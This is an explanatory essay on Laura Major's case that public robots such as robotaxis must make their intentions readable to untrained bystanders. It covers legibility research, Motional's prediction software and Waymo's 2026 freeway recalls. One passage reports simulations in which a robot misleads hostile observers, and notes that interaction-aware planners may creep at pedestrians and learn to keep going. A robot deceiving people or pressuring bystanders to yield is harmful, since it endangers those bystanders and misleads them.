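# Laura Major on how robots should make themselves understood to bystanders

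## Laura Major's case for robots that bystanders can understand

Laura Major is an engineer and the chief executive of Motional, a company that develops self-driving taxis. With Julie Shah, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, she wrote *What To Expect When You’re Expecting Robots* (2020), a book about robots that work in streets, shops and other public places. Much of her thinking concerns bystanders, who did not order the robot, do not run it, and have not been taught how it works. Major argues that a robot in a public place must move and signal so that bystanders can tell what it will do next, and that it must also anticipate what they will do.

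Engineers have long designed complex machines to suit trained users such as pilots. Major started out in this kind of work, and her argument is about what happens when people lack that training.

### From cockpits to robotaxis

Major came to robots through psychology. In MINDWORKS's *Human-Robot Collaboration with Julie Shah and Laura Majors*, a joint podcast interview with Shah, she recalled that before college she thought her interests in engineering and psychology were unrelated. Then, on a campus tour of Georgia Tech, someone pointed out the engineering psychology building, where researchers studied how to design cockpits so that pilots can control the aircraft. She enrolled, did undergraduate research on the subject, and went on to a master's degree at MIT focused on humans and automation.

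She spent the next 12 years at Draper Laboratory, designing decision aids for astronauts and military personnel. One of her first projects was an autonomous flight manager for a return to the Moon. While working on it, she found an Apollo-era paper on the debate over how much control to give the guidance computer and how much to leave to the astronauts. After Draper, she led the development of autonomous drones at CyPhy Works, and in 2020 she became Motional's first chief technology officer. The company confirmed her as chief executive in June 2025, after nine months in the post on an interim basis (Motional, 2025).

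Astronauts train for years with the computer that will help fly their spacecraft, but a tourist who steps off a kerb in Las Vegas in front of a driverless Motional car may have had no training at all. Motional began fully driverless commercial service in the city on 2 December 2026 through the ride-hailing firm Uber, as Nam (2026) reported in *Hyundai Motor's Motional begins commercial service of robotaxi in Las Vegas*. The cars serve the casino district along the Strip as well as downtown.

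Motional began a pilot in Las Vegas in 2022 with safety operators in the driver's seat. The Next Web's *Uber relaunches Motional robotaxis in Las Vegas* (2026) reports that the company paused commercial operations two years before the relaunch and cut about 40% of its workforce, and that its co-founder Aptiv stopped funding it. Service resumed in March 2026, again with an operator on board. Dnistran's *Hyundai's Robotaxi Service Is Now Fully Driverless* describes a driverless fleet of a handful of cars running from noon to 10 p.m., though the company was aiming for hundreds across Las Vegas and Pittsburgh by the end of the month, some of them for testing. Motional has logged more than a million test miles, but it has run a commercial service without a human at the wheel for only a few days.

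### Tools and social entities

The book begins by contrasting two kinds of robot. Most robots so far have been tools, which do a limited set of tasks while a person controls them. A robot that delivers parcels or shops for groceries works on its own, in crowded places that weren't designed for it. Major and Shah argue that this makes it a "social entity", and that whether such robots improve people's lives depends on whether they can behave appropriately. MIT News' *What to Expect When You're Expecting Robots* puts the thesis slightly differently, saying that future robots will work with people rather than for them, and that the two will need some mutual understanding.

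"Social" here does not mean that the robot has a face or a personality. In her closing reflection on *Robots As "Social Entities" with Laura Major*, an episode of the podcast Greater Than Code, Major said she does not want future robots to look too much like people, according to the show notes. Shah said in the joint interview that a human-like form can lead people to trust a robot more than its abilities justify.

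A robot's position among people is what matters, because they have to respond to each other's movements. This became clear in San Francisco in 2017, when local start-ups put delivery robots on the pavements. The robots caused congestion and endangered older residents with disabilities, problems that could affect people who had never ordered a delivery. The city eventually imposed strict limits on the number of robots.

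### Who stands around a robotaxi

Major distinguishes three groups of people whom a robotaxi has to serve, and what separates them is largely what they know.

Passengers have accepted the ride, and they know that the car drives itself and where it is going. Their questions are about particular moments, such as why the car passed so close to a truck, whether it has detected the motorcycle ahead, or how to make it stop early. Motional can address at least some of these questions inside the car. Dnistran reports that the screens in its Las Vegas taxis show the route and a picture of what the sensors detect, from traffic signals to construction cones, and that a recorded voice explains in any of four languages how to start the ride.

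Remote operators help when a car gets stuck. Major's example is a junction where the traffic light has failed and a police officer is directing traffic. Operators can be expected to know the system, but they lack a view from the street, so they need a way to take in the scene as well as a way to control the car.

Major and Shah call pedestrians and the human drivers of other cars "bystanders." A bystander is a person near a robot who neither uses nor supervises it and has had no training with it. Major describes bystanders mostly by what they do not know: the robot's goals, its destination, how it works, and where its blind spots are.

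Bystanders may not know that a robotaxi is a robot. Major pointed out in MINDWORKS that a car can be too far away, or at the wrong angle, for people outside to see whether anyone is in the driver's seat. A pedestrian who mistakes a robotaxi for an ordinary car will use the wrong mental model (their idea of how and why something behaves as it does) to predict what it will do next. They might, for instance, wait for a driver's nod that never comes.

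Bystanders face the same uncertainty indoors. A shopper might meet a robot in a supermarket aisle and not know whether it is checking the shelves, looking for spills or fetching an order, or whether it is about to stop. The shopper also can't tell whether its sensors pick up the toddler next to the trolley, or whether it will wait if the toddler wanders. If a shop assistant were pushing a cart down the aisle, a glance and half a step to one side would settle most of this. With the robot, the shopper has to rely on its movements and any signals its designers added.

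### The argument in four steps

Major's case can be put as three premises and a conclusion. The numbering and wording are reconstructed from her interviews and accounts of the book, and are not her own.

1. Robots will work among people who have had no training with them.
2. To share a space safely and smoothly, people and robots each have to anticipate what the other will do.
3. Nobody can brief bystanders beforehand.
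4. The robot's designers therefore have to carry most of the burden of making these encounters work.

The first premise was a forecast when the book came out. Major expected delivery robots and robotaxis to arrive in certain cities within about three years, with a lot of support from mapping and infrastructure, and to spread more widely over ten. Her own company took about six years to go driverless commercially. Still, the premise now holds. Dnistran reported that Waymo, Tesla and Avride together have more than 1,000 cars on the road in Texas alone.

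The second premise sets two standards, safety and smoothness, and smoothness is the more demanding. MIT News gives the example of a delivery robot that keeps the same distance from every obstacle, whether lamppost or traffic cone. A person pushing a stroller and balancing a cup of coffee comes towards it. A human passer-by would take in the situation and perhaps step aside. People use small cues in such encounters, and the World Economic Forum's *How robots and humans can safely share public spaces* (2025) lists eye contact among the communication channels that robots currently lack. The robot therefore needs some model of the people around it, and they need some way to understand the robot. When the MINDWORKS host asked Major for the one leap she would wish for, she chose the second of these needs, "intelligence that can be predicted by other humans".

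The third premise marks a difference between streets and aviation, from which Major and Shah take many of their examples. They admire the traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which aircraft use to detect one another and work out how to avoid a crash. But TCAS needs equipment in both aircraft and trained pilots to act on its advice, and pedestrians have no transponders or training. Shah has suggested a partial remedy, a baton that a crossing guard could use to signal every nearby robot to pause. It would help the guard and the children at that crossing, but not people elsewhere in town.

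The weakest part of the argument is the step to its conclusion. Even if nobody can brief bystanders, it does not follow that designers must compensate for this alone, because a city could help. Major and Shah themselves propose dedicated robot lanes, similar to bike lanes, and Shah told MIT News that the book gives "equal emphasis" to changing how people live, including their crosswalks and social norms.

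Major seems to assume, without saying so, that designers should bear most of the burden because the company, unlike the bystander, chooses to put the robot on the pavement and can change how it behaves. She comes close to saying this when she discusses moving robots between cities whose residents have different norms and expectations. In that case, she said, "it's us, the designers, that have to learn and evolve". It would be unfair to read her as placing the whole burden on designers.

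### Why not stop for everyone?

A sceptic could dispute the second premise. If a robot halts whenever a person comes near, nobody needs to work out its intentions. The robot would also be easy to predict, since it follows one rule.

Major argues that a safe robot can still be a bad one to have around. She recalled talking to military pilots who had flown near early drones such as the Predator. The drones behaved so differently from piloted aircraft that the pilots kept their distance and left the area. She also took up Shah's example of factory robots that could work safely beside people without contributing much. Major said that putting machines like these on streets and pavements would be "highly disruptive and a nuisance", and that they would fail at the jobs people built them for.

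Shah's factory case shows how a robot can cause damage by stopping. A mobile robot moves along a car assembly line. A worker steps out of position to talk to a colleague, and the robot stops and waits for the space to clear. Nobody is in danger at any point, but the line runs to a schedule, and a ten-second delay can halt the whole line.

The example does not transfer perfectly, because a pavement has no production schedule and a meal delivered ten seconds late harms no one. Delays in traffic do add up, though, and a stopped robotaxi blocks a lane. People can also learn to exploit the rule. The Changing Lanes newsletter essay *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* considers what cities might do about pedestrians who take advantage of cautious robotaxis. One option it discusses is accepting the behaviour. Residents might be pleased to see children crossing safely in the middle of the block and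 older people no longer hurrying to beat the light.

That is a real difficulty for Major. What counts as a nuisance depends on whether one is riding or walking, and she runs a company that sells rides. Someone who thinks cities should belong to people on foot could take her objection as a point in the robot's favour.

Major's stronger argument is that pedestrians about to cross need to know, before they step out, whether a car is going to stop. This applies even to a car that stops for everyone. A robotaxi that always braked at the last safe moment would never hit anyone, but it would leave people stranded on the kerb. *Make Room for Robots* (Moe and Andrews, 2026) quotes a Chicago pedestrian who met a delivery robot coming along the pavement with its headlights at full strength: "we instinctively got out of its way." The robot might have stopped, but the pedestrians moved before they could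 find out. A rule of always stopping would have helped them only if they had known about it and believed it.

### Will people learn?

After enough encounters, bystanders may come to understand delivery robots about as well as they understand buses. This would weaken the third premise, because they would learn from experience even though nobody briefs them.

Major accepts much of this. The Greater Than Code notes list direct exposure as a way for humans to "update" themselves about robots, right after a discussion of the expectations people bring from science fiction. Meeting a real robot presumably does a lot to correct those expectations.

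Major's own remarks elsewhere show why exposure alone is not enough. She said in MINDWORKS that each time airlines introduced new cockpit technology, such as flight management systems, accidents rose before they fell steeply. Those pilots were professionals with instructors, whereas the people learning on a street would not have chosen to take part. On the Las Vegas Strip, many of them are visitors who will leave before they have learned much.

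Major warned that collaboration can suffer when a system keeps adapting while people work with it. She was talking about robots that learn on the job, but a software update could cause the same problem for a pedestrian who had just got used to a car's old behaviour. Waymo and Amazon's Zoox also operate in Las Vegas, and what pedestrians learn from one company's cars may not apply to another's.

People can also learn the wrong thing from exposure to robots. In Publishers Weekly's *Things to Come* (2020), Major explained that the book has a chapter called "When Robots Are Too Good" because a robot may do its job so well that people begin to rely on it too much, or use it in ways its designers never intended. Researchers use the term overtrust for relying on a robot more than its abilities justify. A pedestrian who has watched fifty robotaxis stop may not look up for the next one. The military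 pilots also had plenty of exposure to drones, and they learned to stay away from them.

So exposure helps most when a robot behaves consistently enough for people to learn what to expect. A newcomer may need only a few crossings to learn how a car yields if it slows in the same recognisable way each time. But even people who have lived beside the car for years may be unable to predict it if its braking varies for reasons that no one outside can see. Its designers are responsible for making that behaviour consistent.

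## What makes a robot's behaviour readable

In the MINDWORKS interview, Major asked whether engineers have to "change the fundamental decision-making of the robot" before bystanders can understand and predict it. She called this a big gap. It would be easier to leave the robot's decisions alone and add lights or sounds to explain them.

The military pilots who kept clear of early drones are a reason to doubt that this would be enough. A pilot can often guess what another aircraft will do by imagining being in its cockpit, but this presumably worked badly with those drones because they flew so unlike piloted planes. People on a pavement can't always keep their distance as the pilots did. Major did not say which manoeuvres bothered the pilots, so her story doesn't show what the drones' designers should have changed.

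### Observable, predictable, directable

The notes to Major's January 2021 appearance on Greater Than Code list three words under robots as "social entities": observable, predictable and directable. The notes do not explain them, but the same three ideas are at the centre of coactive design, a method for building robots that work in teams with people. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014), in *Coactive Design*, define them as follows:

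- **Observability:** a robot makes the relevant parts of its status, and of what it knows about the task and its surroundings, apparent to others.
- **Predictability:** others can rely on the robot's actions when they plan their own.
- **Directability:** others can influence what the robot does, and it can influence them.

*How to make automated systems team players*, an earlier chapter on automation, already called for observability and directability. It said users should see both what an automated system was doing and what it would do next. Johnson and colleagues treat the latter as a separate requirement, predictability.

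Johnson and colleagues had teammates in mind. One of their examples is a railway engine and a cargo car, which depend on each other because they share the job of moving freight. A bystander and a robotaxi have no shared job. The pedestrian wants to cross the road and the car is taking somebody else to a hotel, but for a few seconds what each does depends on the other.

Bystanders may have little ability to direct a robot. Johnson and colleagues define directing to include suggestions and warnings as well as commands. By that definition, a pedestrian who makes a car slow down by stepping to the edge of the kerb has directed it. But the pedestrian can't tell the car to reverse or go around, and has no way of knowing which gestures will work. Even a police officer may not have much more control. In Major's example, the car needs a remote operator when an officer is directing traffic at a failed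 light.

Robots can't easily direct bystanders either. Shah said in the same interview that a factory robot can beep at people in its way, but that they sometimes won't move unless they understand what will happen if they stay. Since neither can do much to direct the other, bystanders depend heavily on being able to predict what the robot will do.

### Two meanings of "predictable"

Johnson and colleagues use "predictability" both for matching people's expectations and for letting people work out a purpose from an action. They combine the two for simplicity, and note that *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) separates them. Major mostly talks about behaviour that people can understand and predict, which also covers both. The research field's narrower terms are useful because a robot can do well on one and badly on the other.

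Predictability, in the narrow sense, is how closely a robot's behaviour matches what an observer who knows its goal would expect. Legibility is how quickly and confidently an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, illustrate the difference with handwriting. Your friends would expect your diary to be in your usual scrawl, but they might struggle to read it.

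The meaning of "legibility" still varies. *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), for example, uses the word for how correctly people interpret a robot's explicit messages.

Dragan and Srinivasa score predictability like this:

predictability(ξ) = exp(−C[ξ])

Here ξ is the robot's path from start to goal, including its timing. C[ξ] is the path's cost, or how inefficient it would seem to the observer. The cost might simply be the path's length. The exponential function, exp, turns a cost of zero into a score of 1 and higher costs into scores closer to 0. The formula is based on a psychological finding that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently.

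Legibility takes two steps. The first is to calculate how likely each possible goal looks to someone who has seen only part of the path:

P(G | s) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[s] − V(Q, G)) / exp(−V(S, G))

In this formula, G is a possible goal, and s is the part of the path the observer has seen, from the start S to the robot's current position Q. P(G) is the probability the observer gave that goal before the robot moved, and P(G | s) is the probability after seeing s. C[s] is the cost of the movement so far. V(Q, G) and V(S, G) are the lowest possible costs of reaching G from Q and from S. Z scales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. A goal becomes less likely if the robot would have gone out of its way to reach it by this route.

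The second step averages the probability of the true goal over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(R | s(t)) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

R is the robot's real goal, s(t) is what the observer has seen by time t, and the integrals run from the beginning of the movement to the end. The weight f(t) is larger at the beginning, so a robot scores well if observers guess its goal correctly early on. One choice is f(t) = T − t, where T is the total duration.

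The two scores can conflict when several goals lie close together. Suppose a robot arm is reaching for the right-hand one of two neighbouring bottles. The direct route is the most efficient, so it is also the most predictable. But for much of the way it is nearly the most efficient route to the left-hand bottle too, so an observer can't tell which one the robot is reaching for. If the hand swings out to the right, the left-hand bottle soon looks unlikely, which makes the movement more legible, but the detour also makes it less predictable.

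This swing emerged when Dragan and Srinivasa maximised the legibility score, without their programming it explicitly. Animators have long used the same technique, which they call exaggeration. Boston Dynamics (2026), announcing a webinar on its humanoid robot Atlas, described combining engineering with classic animation techniques to make robots "entirely predictable". However, exaggeration can make robots less predictable in the narrow sense of the word.

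The conflict doesn't always arise. If the possible goals lie in opposite directions, the direct route rules out the wrong one immediately. With three objects in a row, the most legible route to the middle one is straight ahead, because a swing to either side would suggest a different object.

### Do people read movement this way?

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction on 432 people recruited online. The participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human arm, each moving towards one of two targets. Some participants rated how well the movement matched what they had expected. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal.

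The exaggerated movements scored better on combined speed and correctness, averaging 6.75 against 5.73 for the direct ones. The direct movements matched expectations better by 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. Both effects were small, and for HERB the direct reach was no more predictable than the exaggerated one.

The researchers then asked five other people how they expected HERB to reach for the bottle, and got five different answers. One thought its hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. This is a serious problem for the theory, because C is supposed to represent what the observer expects, and people who don't know a robot may expect different things of it. Bystanders, by definition, have had no training that would make their expectations more alike.

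Exaggeration also helps only up to a point. In a second experiment, with 297 usable responses, the dot's movement became more legible as the researchers allowed larger detours, but then the score levelled off. They had predicted that it would fall, so they ran a follow-up in which 90 people judged the movement halfway through. Those who saw the most extreme detour were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither target. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore limit how inefficient a legible path can be, and call the paths within that limit a "trust region".

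### A car approaching a crossing

The same reasoning applies to braking, which pedestrians use as a cue, according to Motional's own studies. A car travelling at 12 metres per second (about 43 km/h) that is going to stop for someone waiting at a crossing could brake at 4 m/s² from 18 metres away, or at 2 m/s² from 36 metres away. These distances come from d = v²/2a, where d is the stopping distance, v the speed and a the deceleration.

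The hard stop takes 3 seconds and the gentle one takes 6, but the car that brakes hard travels another 18 metres at full speed before braking, which takes 1.5 seconds. Counting from the 36-metre mark, it comes to rest after 4.5 seconds, compared with 6 for the car that brakes gently. With the gentle stop, the pedestrian sees the braking begin 1.5 seconds earlier and the passenger arrives 1.5 seconds later.

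To see what the early start is worth, suppose the pedestrian begins by thinking there is a 50% chance that the car will stop, and checks again 1.5 seconds after it passes the 36-metre mark. Suppose also that by then 80% of cars that are going to stop have visibly slowed, compared with 10% of cars that aren't. These percentages are only illustrative. The gently braking car is down to 9 m/s, so the pedestrian can see it slowing, and Bayes' rule gives:

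P(stop | slowing) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) ≈ 0.89

The other car is still doing 12 m/s. Only 20% of stopping cars look like that at this point, compared with 90% of the rest:

P(stop | not slowing) = (0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 0.18

Both cars will stop, but the pedestrian now thinks the late-braking car probably won't. After another 1.5 seconds, both have slowed to 6 m/s, but the gently braking car is 9 metres from the crossing and the late-braking car is 4.5 metres away.

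Whether the gentle stop is also less predictable depends on what the pedestrian thinks cars are trying to do. If the pedestrian thinks they are trying to save time, the hard stop is more predictable because it takes less time. If the pedestrian thinks they are trying to give a comfortable ride, discomfort could be measured as the square of the deceleration multiplied by the braking time. That gives 24 for the gentle stop and 48 for the hard one, so the gentle stop would be both more predictable and more legible.

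Braking even earlier would not necessarily help. At 1 m/s² the car would have to start 72 metres away and would take 12 seconds to stop. After the first 1.5 seconds it would still be doing 10.5 m/s, which a pedestrian might not notice. Someone who did notice might think the driver was looking for an address, so the car's intention would be unclear, like that of the dot that seemed to be heading for neither target.

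### Several people watching at once

The legibility formula assumes one observer who sees the whole movement, but several people may be watching a car at once. A pedestrian at the crossing wants to know whether it will stop, while a cyclist beside it wants to know whether it will turn. They also see the car from different angles, and a parked van may hide it from one of them until the last moment.

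In the simulations in *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026), each observer sees only part of the area, and the planner scores legibility using only what that observer can see. In one case, the path that was most legible overall lay entirely outside the observer's field of view. The observer learned more from an ordinary straight path because it passed through that field of view.

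When the planner took the observer's view into account, it found a path that scored 0.452, compared with 0.440 for the straight one. The gain was tiny because staying in view for longer meant heading more towards the wrong goals.

The researchers also simulated hostile observers for the robot to mislead. When a friendly and a hostile observer watched the same area, misleading the hostile one made the robot's path less clear to the friendly one. A delivery robot would rarely need to deceive anyone, but it has a milder version of this problem whenever a movement that is clear to one person is ambiguous to another.

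Everyone in these simulations stood still, and the planner had exact information about what each of them could see, neither of which would be true at a busy junction. For cars, it may be more practical to find behaviour that people interpret the same way from most angles than to plan different behaviour for each bystander.

### When the plan changes

Legibility in its original form assumes that the robot has one goal and sticks to it. Robots among people often can't stick to one goal, and the goal may not be what people need to know. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor cares whether it will pass on the left or the right, not which office it is going to.

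Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis tested this in a corridor two metres wide (*Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, 2026). Forty-five participants each walked back and forth while a wheeled robot came the other way. The robot ran five versions of its software, and participants rated its competence on a nine-point scale after each one.

| What the robot's movement was meant to reveal | Competence |
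|---|---|
| Passing side, reinforcing whichever side was emerging | 5.75 |
| Passing side, adapted to the side the person seemed to prefer | 5.66 |
| Passing side, chosen at random and then fixed | 5.05 |
| Nothing in particular | 5.05 |
| Which end of the corridor it was heading for | 4.62 |

The two versions that adapted to the person did significantly better than the other three. People also walked more smoothly with all three passing-side versions than with the one that signalled its destination. A robot can evidently change its plan and still be easy to deal with, at least when it does so in response to what the person is doing.

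But the participants found no version significantly better at letting them tell quickly and accurately "where the robot wants to go". That may have been the wrong question to ask about which side a robot passes on. People may also have liked the adaptive versions because they got out of the way, not because they were easier to read.

The participants were mostly students, and the robot moved at a third of a metre per second. Changing plans is riskier for a car, because a pedestrian who has stepped out on seeing it slow down needs it to keep slowing.

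Goyal and colleagues ran a second study, with 45 participants, on the effects of distraction. In their version of the formula, an inattentive observer assigns more similar probabilities to the different goals, so that person learns less from the same movement. Legible movement still helped distracted people walk smoothly, although their ratings did not consistently reflect this.

The experiments also suggest an answer to Major's question about the robot's basic decision-making. Dragan and colleagues had concluded in 2013 that robots "must change the way they plan their motion". In the corridor, all five versions used the same underlying planner, which weighed safety and efficiency, and four added a reward for movement that made the robot's intention clear. So the engineers had to change the decision-making but did not have to rebuild it from scratch.

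A robot may also be undecided. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) deals with robots that a person partly controls and that have to guess what their user wants. The robot's movement shows its current guess, and how much control it takes over shows how confident it is. A robotaxi unsure whether someone is about to cross might similarly slow a little before committing, though a bystander could easily mistake this for a decision to stop.

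### Software that learns

Engineers increasingly train robots to move legibly instead of writing the rules by hand. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a system that lets them adjust how legible a robot's movements are. The system succeeded in every test of reaching for a block, and at the highest legibility setting its movements were about as legible as those of an earlier trained system.

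*Encoding Predictability and Legibility for Style-Conditioned Diffusion Policy* (2026) criticises that earlier system for not accounting for how ambiguous a scene is. Ambiguity matters on a street because a car needs to make its intentions especially clear at a crowded crossing but can drive normally on an empty road.

Faria, Melo and Paiva (2025), in *Teammates, Am I Clear?*, trained software agents to work in pairs. The leader knew which items the pair had to collect and in what order, and the follower had to work this out by watching. Pairs with a leader trained to be legible generally did as well as or better than pairs whose leader took the most efficient actions. But the researchers programmed the follower to infer goals using Bayes' rule, as the theory assumes observers do, and people may not infer goals this way.

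Researchers working on learned driving have also tried to explain a car's behaviour afterwards. In *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs*, Montese, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues (2025) extract a vehicle's likely intentions from recorded city driving. Such explanations could help an engineer or an accident investigator, but they are no use to someone standing at the kerb.

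Major is concerned about software that keeps learning after release. She said in the interview that most robots are safety-critical, so any significant change needs rigorous testing before it reaches the public. Her warning about systems that keep adapting while people work with them also applies here.

In the crossing example, suppose an update makes the cars slow down a little near every crossing as a precaution, even when they are going to drive through. The share of non-stopping cars that slow visibly rises from 10% to 50%, so the chance that a slowing car will stop drops from 89% to about 62%. A pedestrian who learned from the old cars will still trust the signal as much as before and step out. Ordinary safety tests might miss the problem, because the new cars brake at least as cautiously as the old ones.

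## Why the robot must also anticipate people

A car that brakes early to show a pedestrian that it will stop must first work out that the pedestrian wants to cross. In the crossing example, the gently braking car has to guess this 1.5 seconds sooner than the hard-braking one, when the pedestrian may still be walking towards the kerb. If it often slows for people who are only waiting for a bus, they will learn to ignore its braking.

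A robot needs some idea of what people are about to do to time its signals well. Shah said in MINDWORKS that treating "humans as more than obstacles" is a good starting point. Unlike an obstacle, which has a position and perhaps a speed, a person is also trying to get somewhere, finds some movements harder than others, and reacts to the robot.

### The stroller and the assembly line

A delivery robot that detects only obstacles treats a person with a stroller and a coffee as a wide, slow object. To do better, the robot needs to estimate the person's likely path, which may leave too little room for both of them. It also needs to guess the person's goal, because it should respond differently to someone about to turn into a doorway than to someone who will keep walking.

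The robot also has to judge who should give way. With one hand on the stroller and the other holding a hot drink, the person would find it hard to swerve and even harder to get the stroller down off the kerb, so the robot should move. Local norms affect which side it should move to. A robot that got all this right would pull over early, which would also show the person what it was going to do.

Shah's factory robot, stopped behind a worker, may know exactly where the worker is standing, but it doesn't know why. It makes sense to wait a moment if the worker has stepped over for a few words with a colleague, but the robot should look for another way round if the worker has started a longer job there. Shah wants such robots to model where people will be and why, including their priorities and preferences in their work.

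She added that engineers can't simply program all this in advance. In laboratory studies, teams did better when the system gathered data and adapted than when engineers had hard-coded how it worked and communicated with its human partner.

### How Motional predicts road users

Motional's cars continuously make predictions of this kind, using software that Kapania (2025) describes in *Why is Behavior Prediction Important for Autonomous Driving?* A neural network takes in how nearby road users are moving, the shape of the road, and context such as turn signals and traffic lights. It produces several possible futures for each cyclist, pedestrian and vehicle. Engineers used to pass these forecasts to a separate planner that followed written rules, but they increasingly use the same kind of model to propose the car's own path.

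The network learns from recorded driving. Motional expanded its training set fortyfold in a year, to hundreds of millions of samples. It also built special sets of difficult cases, such as jaywalkers on busy streets and scooters moving from the pavement onto the road.

Motional found that standard accuracy scores were a poor guide to how well the car drove. One common score is the average distance between where the model predicted people would be and where they went. Suppose 100 pedestrians are standing at the kerb, and 5 of them are about to step out at 1.4 metres per second. A model that predicts all 100 will stay put is exactly right about 95 and, over the next 3 seconds, wrong about the other 5 by an average of 2.1 metres. Its average error across all 100 is only about 10 centimetres, even though it missed all 5 pedestrians the car needed to stop for. Motional therefore also measures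 how early its models predict particular events, such as a vehicle cutting in or a jaywalker crossing.

Kapania reports that more and better data improved Motional's measures of ride comfort by nearly 50%. With less data, the model sometimes wrongly predicted that a neighbouring vehicle would cut in, and the car tapped its brakes. Motional counts this as passenger discomfort, but it also gives a false signal to anyone watching from the kerb, which a comfort score would not measure.

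Larger models can instead make unrealistic forecasts, such as predicting that a vehicle is about to park when it is only slowing for a stop sign.

### The robot's own move changes theirs

Even a very accurate forecast can mislead a robot if it leaves out the robot's own influence. Suppose a car needs to merge into a busy lane. If it stays where it is, the driver behind the gap leaves enough room one time in ten. If it starts to move across, the driver makes room seven times in ten:

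P(room | scene) = 0.1

P(room | scene, car starts to merge) = 0.7

These numbers are illustrative. A planner that forecasts the other driver's move before choosing its own uses the 0.1, so it waits. In heavy traffic it may wait indefinitely, which roboticists call the frozen-robot problem. Shah gave a smaller example of the same influence. In one experiment, people walking past a robot took a long, strange arc around it when its head camera turned to follow them, but not when the camera pointed straight ahead. On a car assembly line, she said, a detour of a second or two can ruin the business case for the robot.

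Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2026), in *INTERACT*, build this influence into a driving system. The system first picks five varied manoeuvres, such as staying in lane or merging early. For each one, a prediction model plays out the next few seconds with the car committed to that manoeuvre and everyone else free to respond. The system then adjusts the details of each manoeuvre to raise this score:

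score = quality of the path, given the predicted reactions − λ × average distance from the original manoeuvre

Quality covers collisions, comfort and progress. The second term, weighted by λ, keeps the car close to the manoeuvre for which the system predicted reactions. Finally, the car takes the best of the five adjusted paths.

This saves a lot of computing, but it assumes that other people respond to the intention behind a movement rather than its exact shape, which is only safe if they can tell what the intention is. If a merge looks to other drivers like absent-minded drifting, they won't react as the model predicts. The two halves of Major's argument therefore depend on each other, because people are harder to predict when the robot near them is hard to read.

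In 30 simulated lane changes, the system scored 89.1 out of 100. When the researchers left the car's own plan out of the system's forecasts, the score fell by 4.4 points, mainly because the car made less progress. The same change made almost no difference on a broader set of difficult scenarios. The car's influence on others seems to matter most when somebody has to make room for it. A robot on a crowded pavement may need people to make room much of the time, but the lane changes involved other vehicles rather than pedestrians.

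The simulated drivers were also simpler than real ones. In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier planner on the same lane changes, and its score dropped from 81 to 70 when they switched to simulated drivers that behaved more like humans. That planner models the car and other road users as repeatedly adjusting their plans to each other. It also checks whether people are reacting as expected and drives more cautiously when they aren't.

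According to *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), planners that expect others to react may become too aggressive because they count on others to yield. Some probe other drivers to find out how cooperative they are. A robot that did this to pedestrians would creep towards them to see whether they back off. The Chicago pedestrians who jumped out of a delivery robot's way would show up in its data as people who yield, and a robot trained on enough encounters like that could learn to keep going.

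### Scarce data and local habits

Shah said in 2021 that "we don't have data sets on human behavior". That is largely no longer true for ordinary driving, because Motional has hundreds of millions of samples. Those samples are less help with unusual events, or for a company putting its first delivery robots on a town's pavements.

Shah noted that people also drive and walk differently in different cities and even at different junctions. This is one reason Major expected it to be hard to move robots between cities. A model trained in Las Vegas might predict pedestrians' behaviour poorly in Pittsburgh, however much Las Vegas data it had.

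Shah's laboratory works on learning about people from few examples, which she calls the small data problem. She illustrated it with underground trains. In Boston, people call a train inbound until it reaches Park Street, in the middle of the line, and outbound after that. In New York, a train is uptown or downtown until it turns round at the end of the line. Passengers in the two cities have different mental models of trains that behave in the same way. Shah said that a machine can recover a person's model even if the person marks only the point where the label changes.

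*Trends in Motion Prediction* (2025) describes another approach, in which a system adds unfamiliar situations to its database and learns from them. This can help only after the robot has encountered such a situation at least once, possibly with people in its path.

### Waymo on the freeway

In November 2026 Waymo's robotaxis mishandled several situations that people were managing on the spot on California's freeways. On 5 November three of them drove into an active construction closure on Route 101. The next day another came up behind a traffic break on Interstate 280, where highway patrol cars were holding back traffic so that debris could be removed. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes the car edging towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitating. Officers closed the gap, and the car went back into line.

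Most human drivers would have understood that the patrol cars were holding everyone back and that the gap was not for them to use. A planner searching for free road would have treated the gap as an opening. The video can't show how Waymo's software processed the patrol cars, though, and the construction incidents may have had more to do with recognising cones and signs than with understanding people.

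California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then suspended freeway trips in its other cities too. The company recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles after eleven closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). None caused a collision or injury, but Waymo still had no final fix by the end of the month. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall, in June, after robotaxis drove past ramp-closure signs into work zones.

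A second November recall bears more directly on Major and Shah's argument. It followed a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the robotaxi followed the officer's directions, but then something temporarily blocked its view. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for hand signals. A human driver would assume that the officer was still there and the instruction still held. Waymo finished updating its software for this on 6 November.

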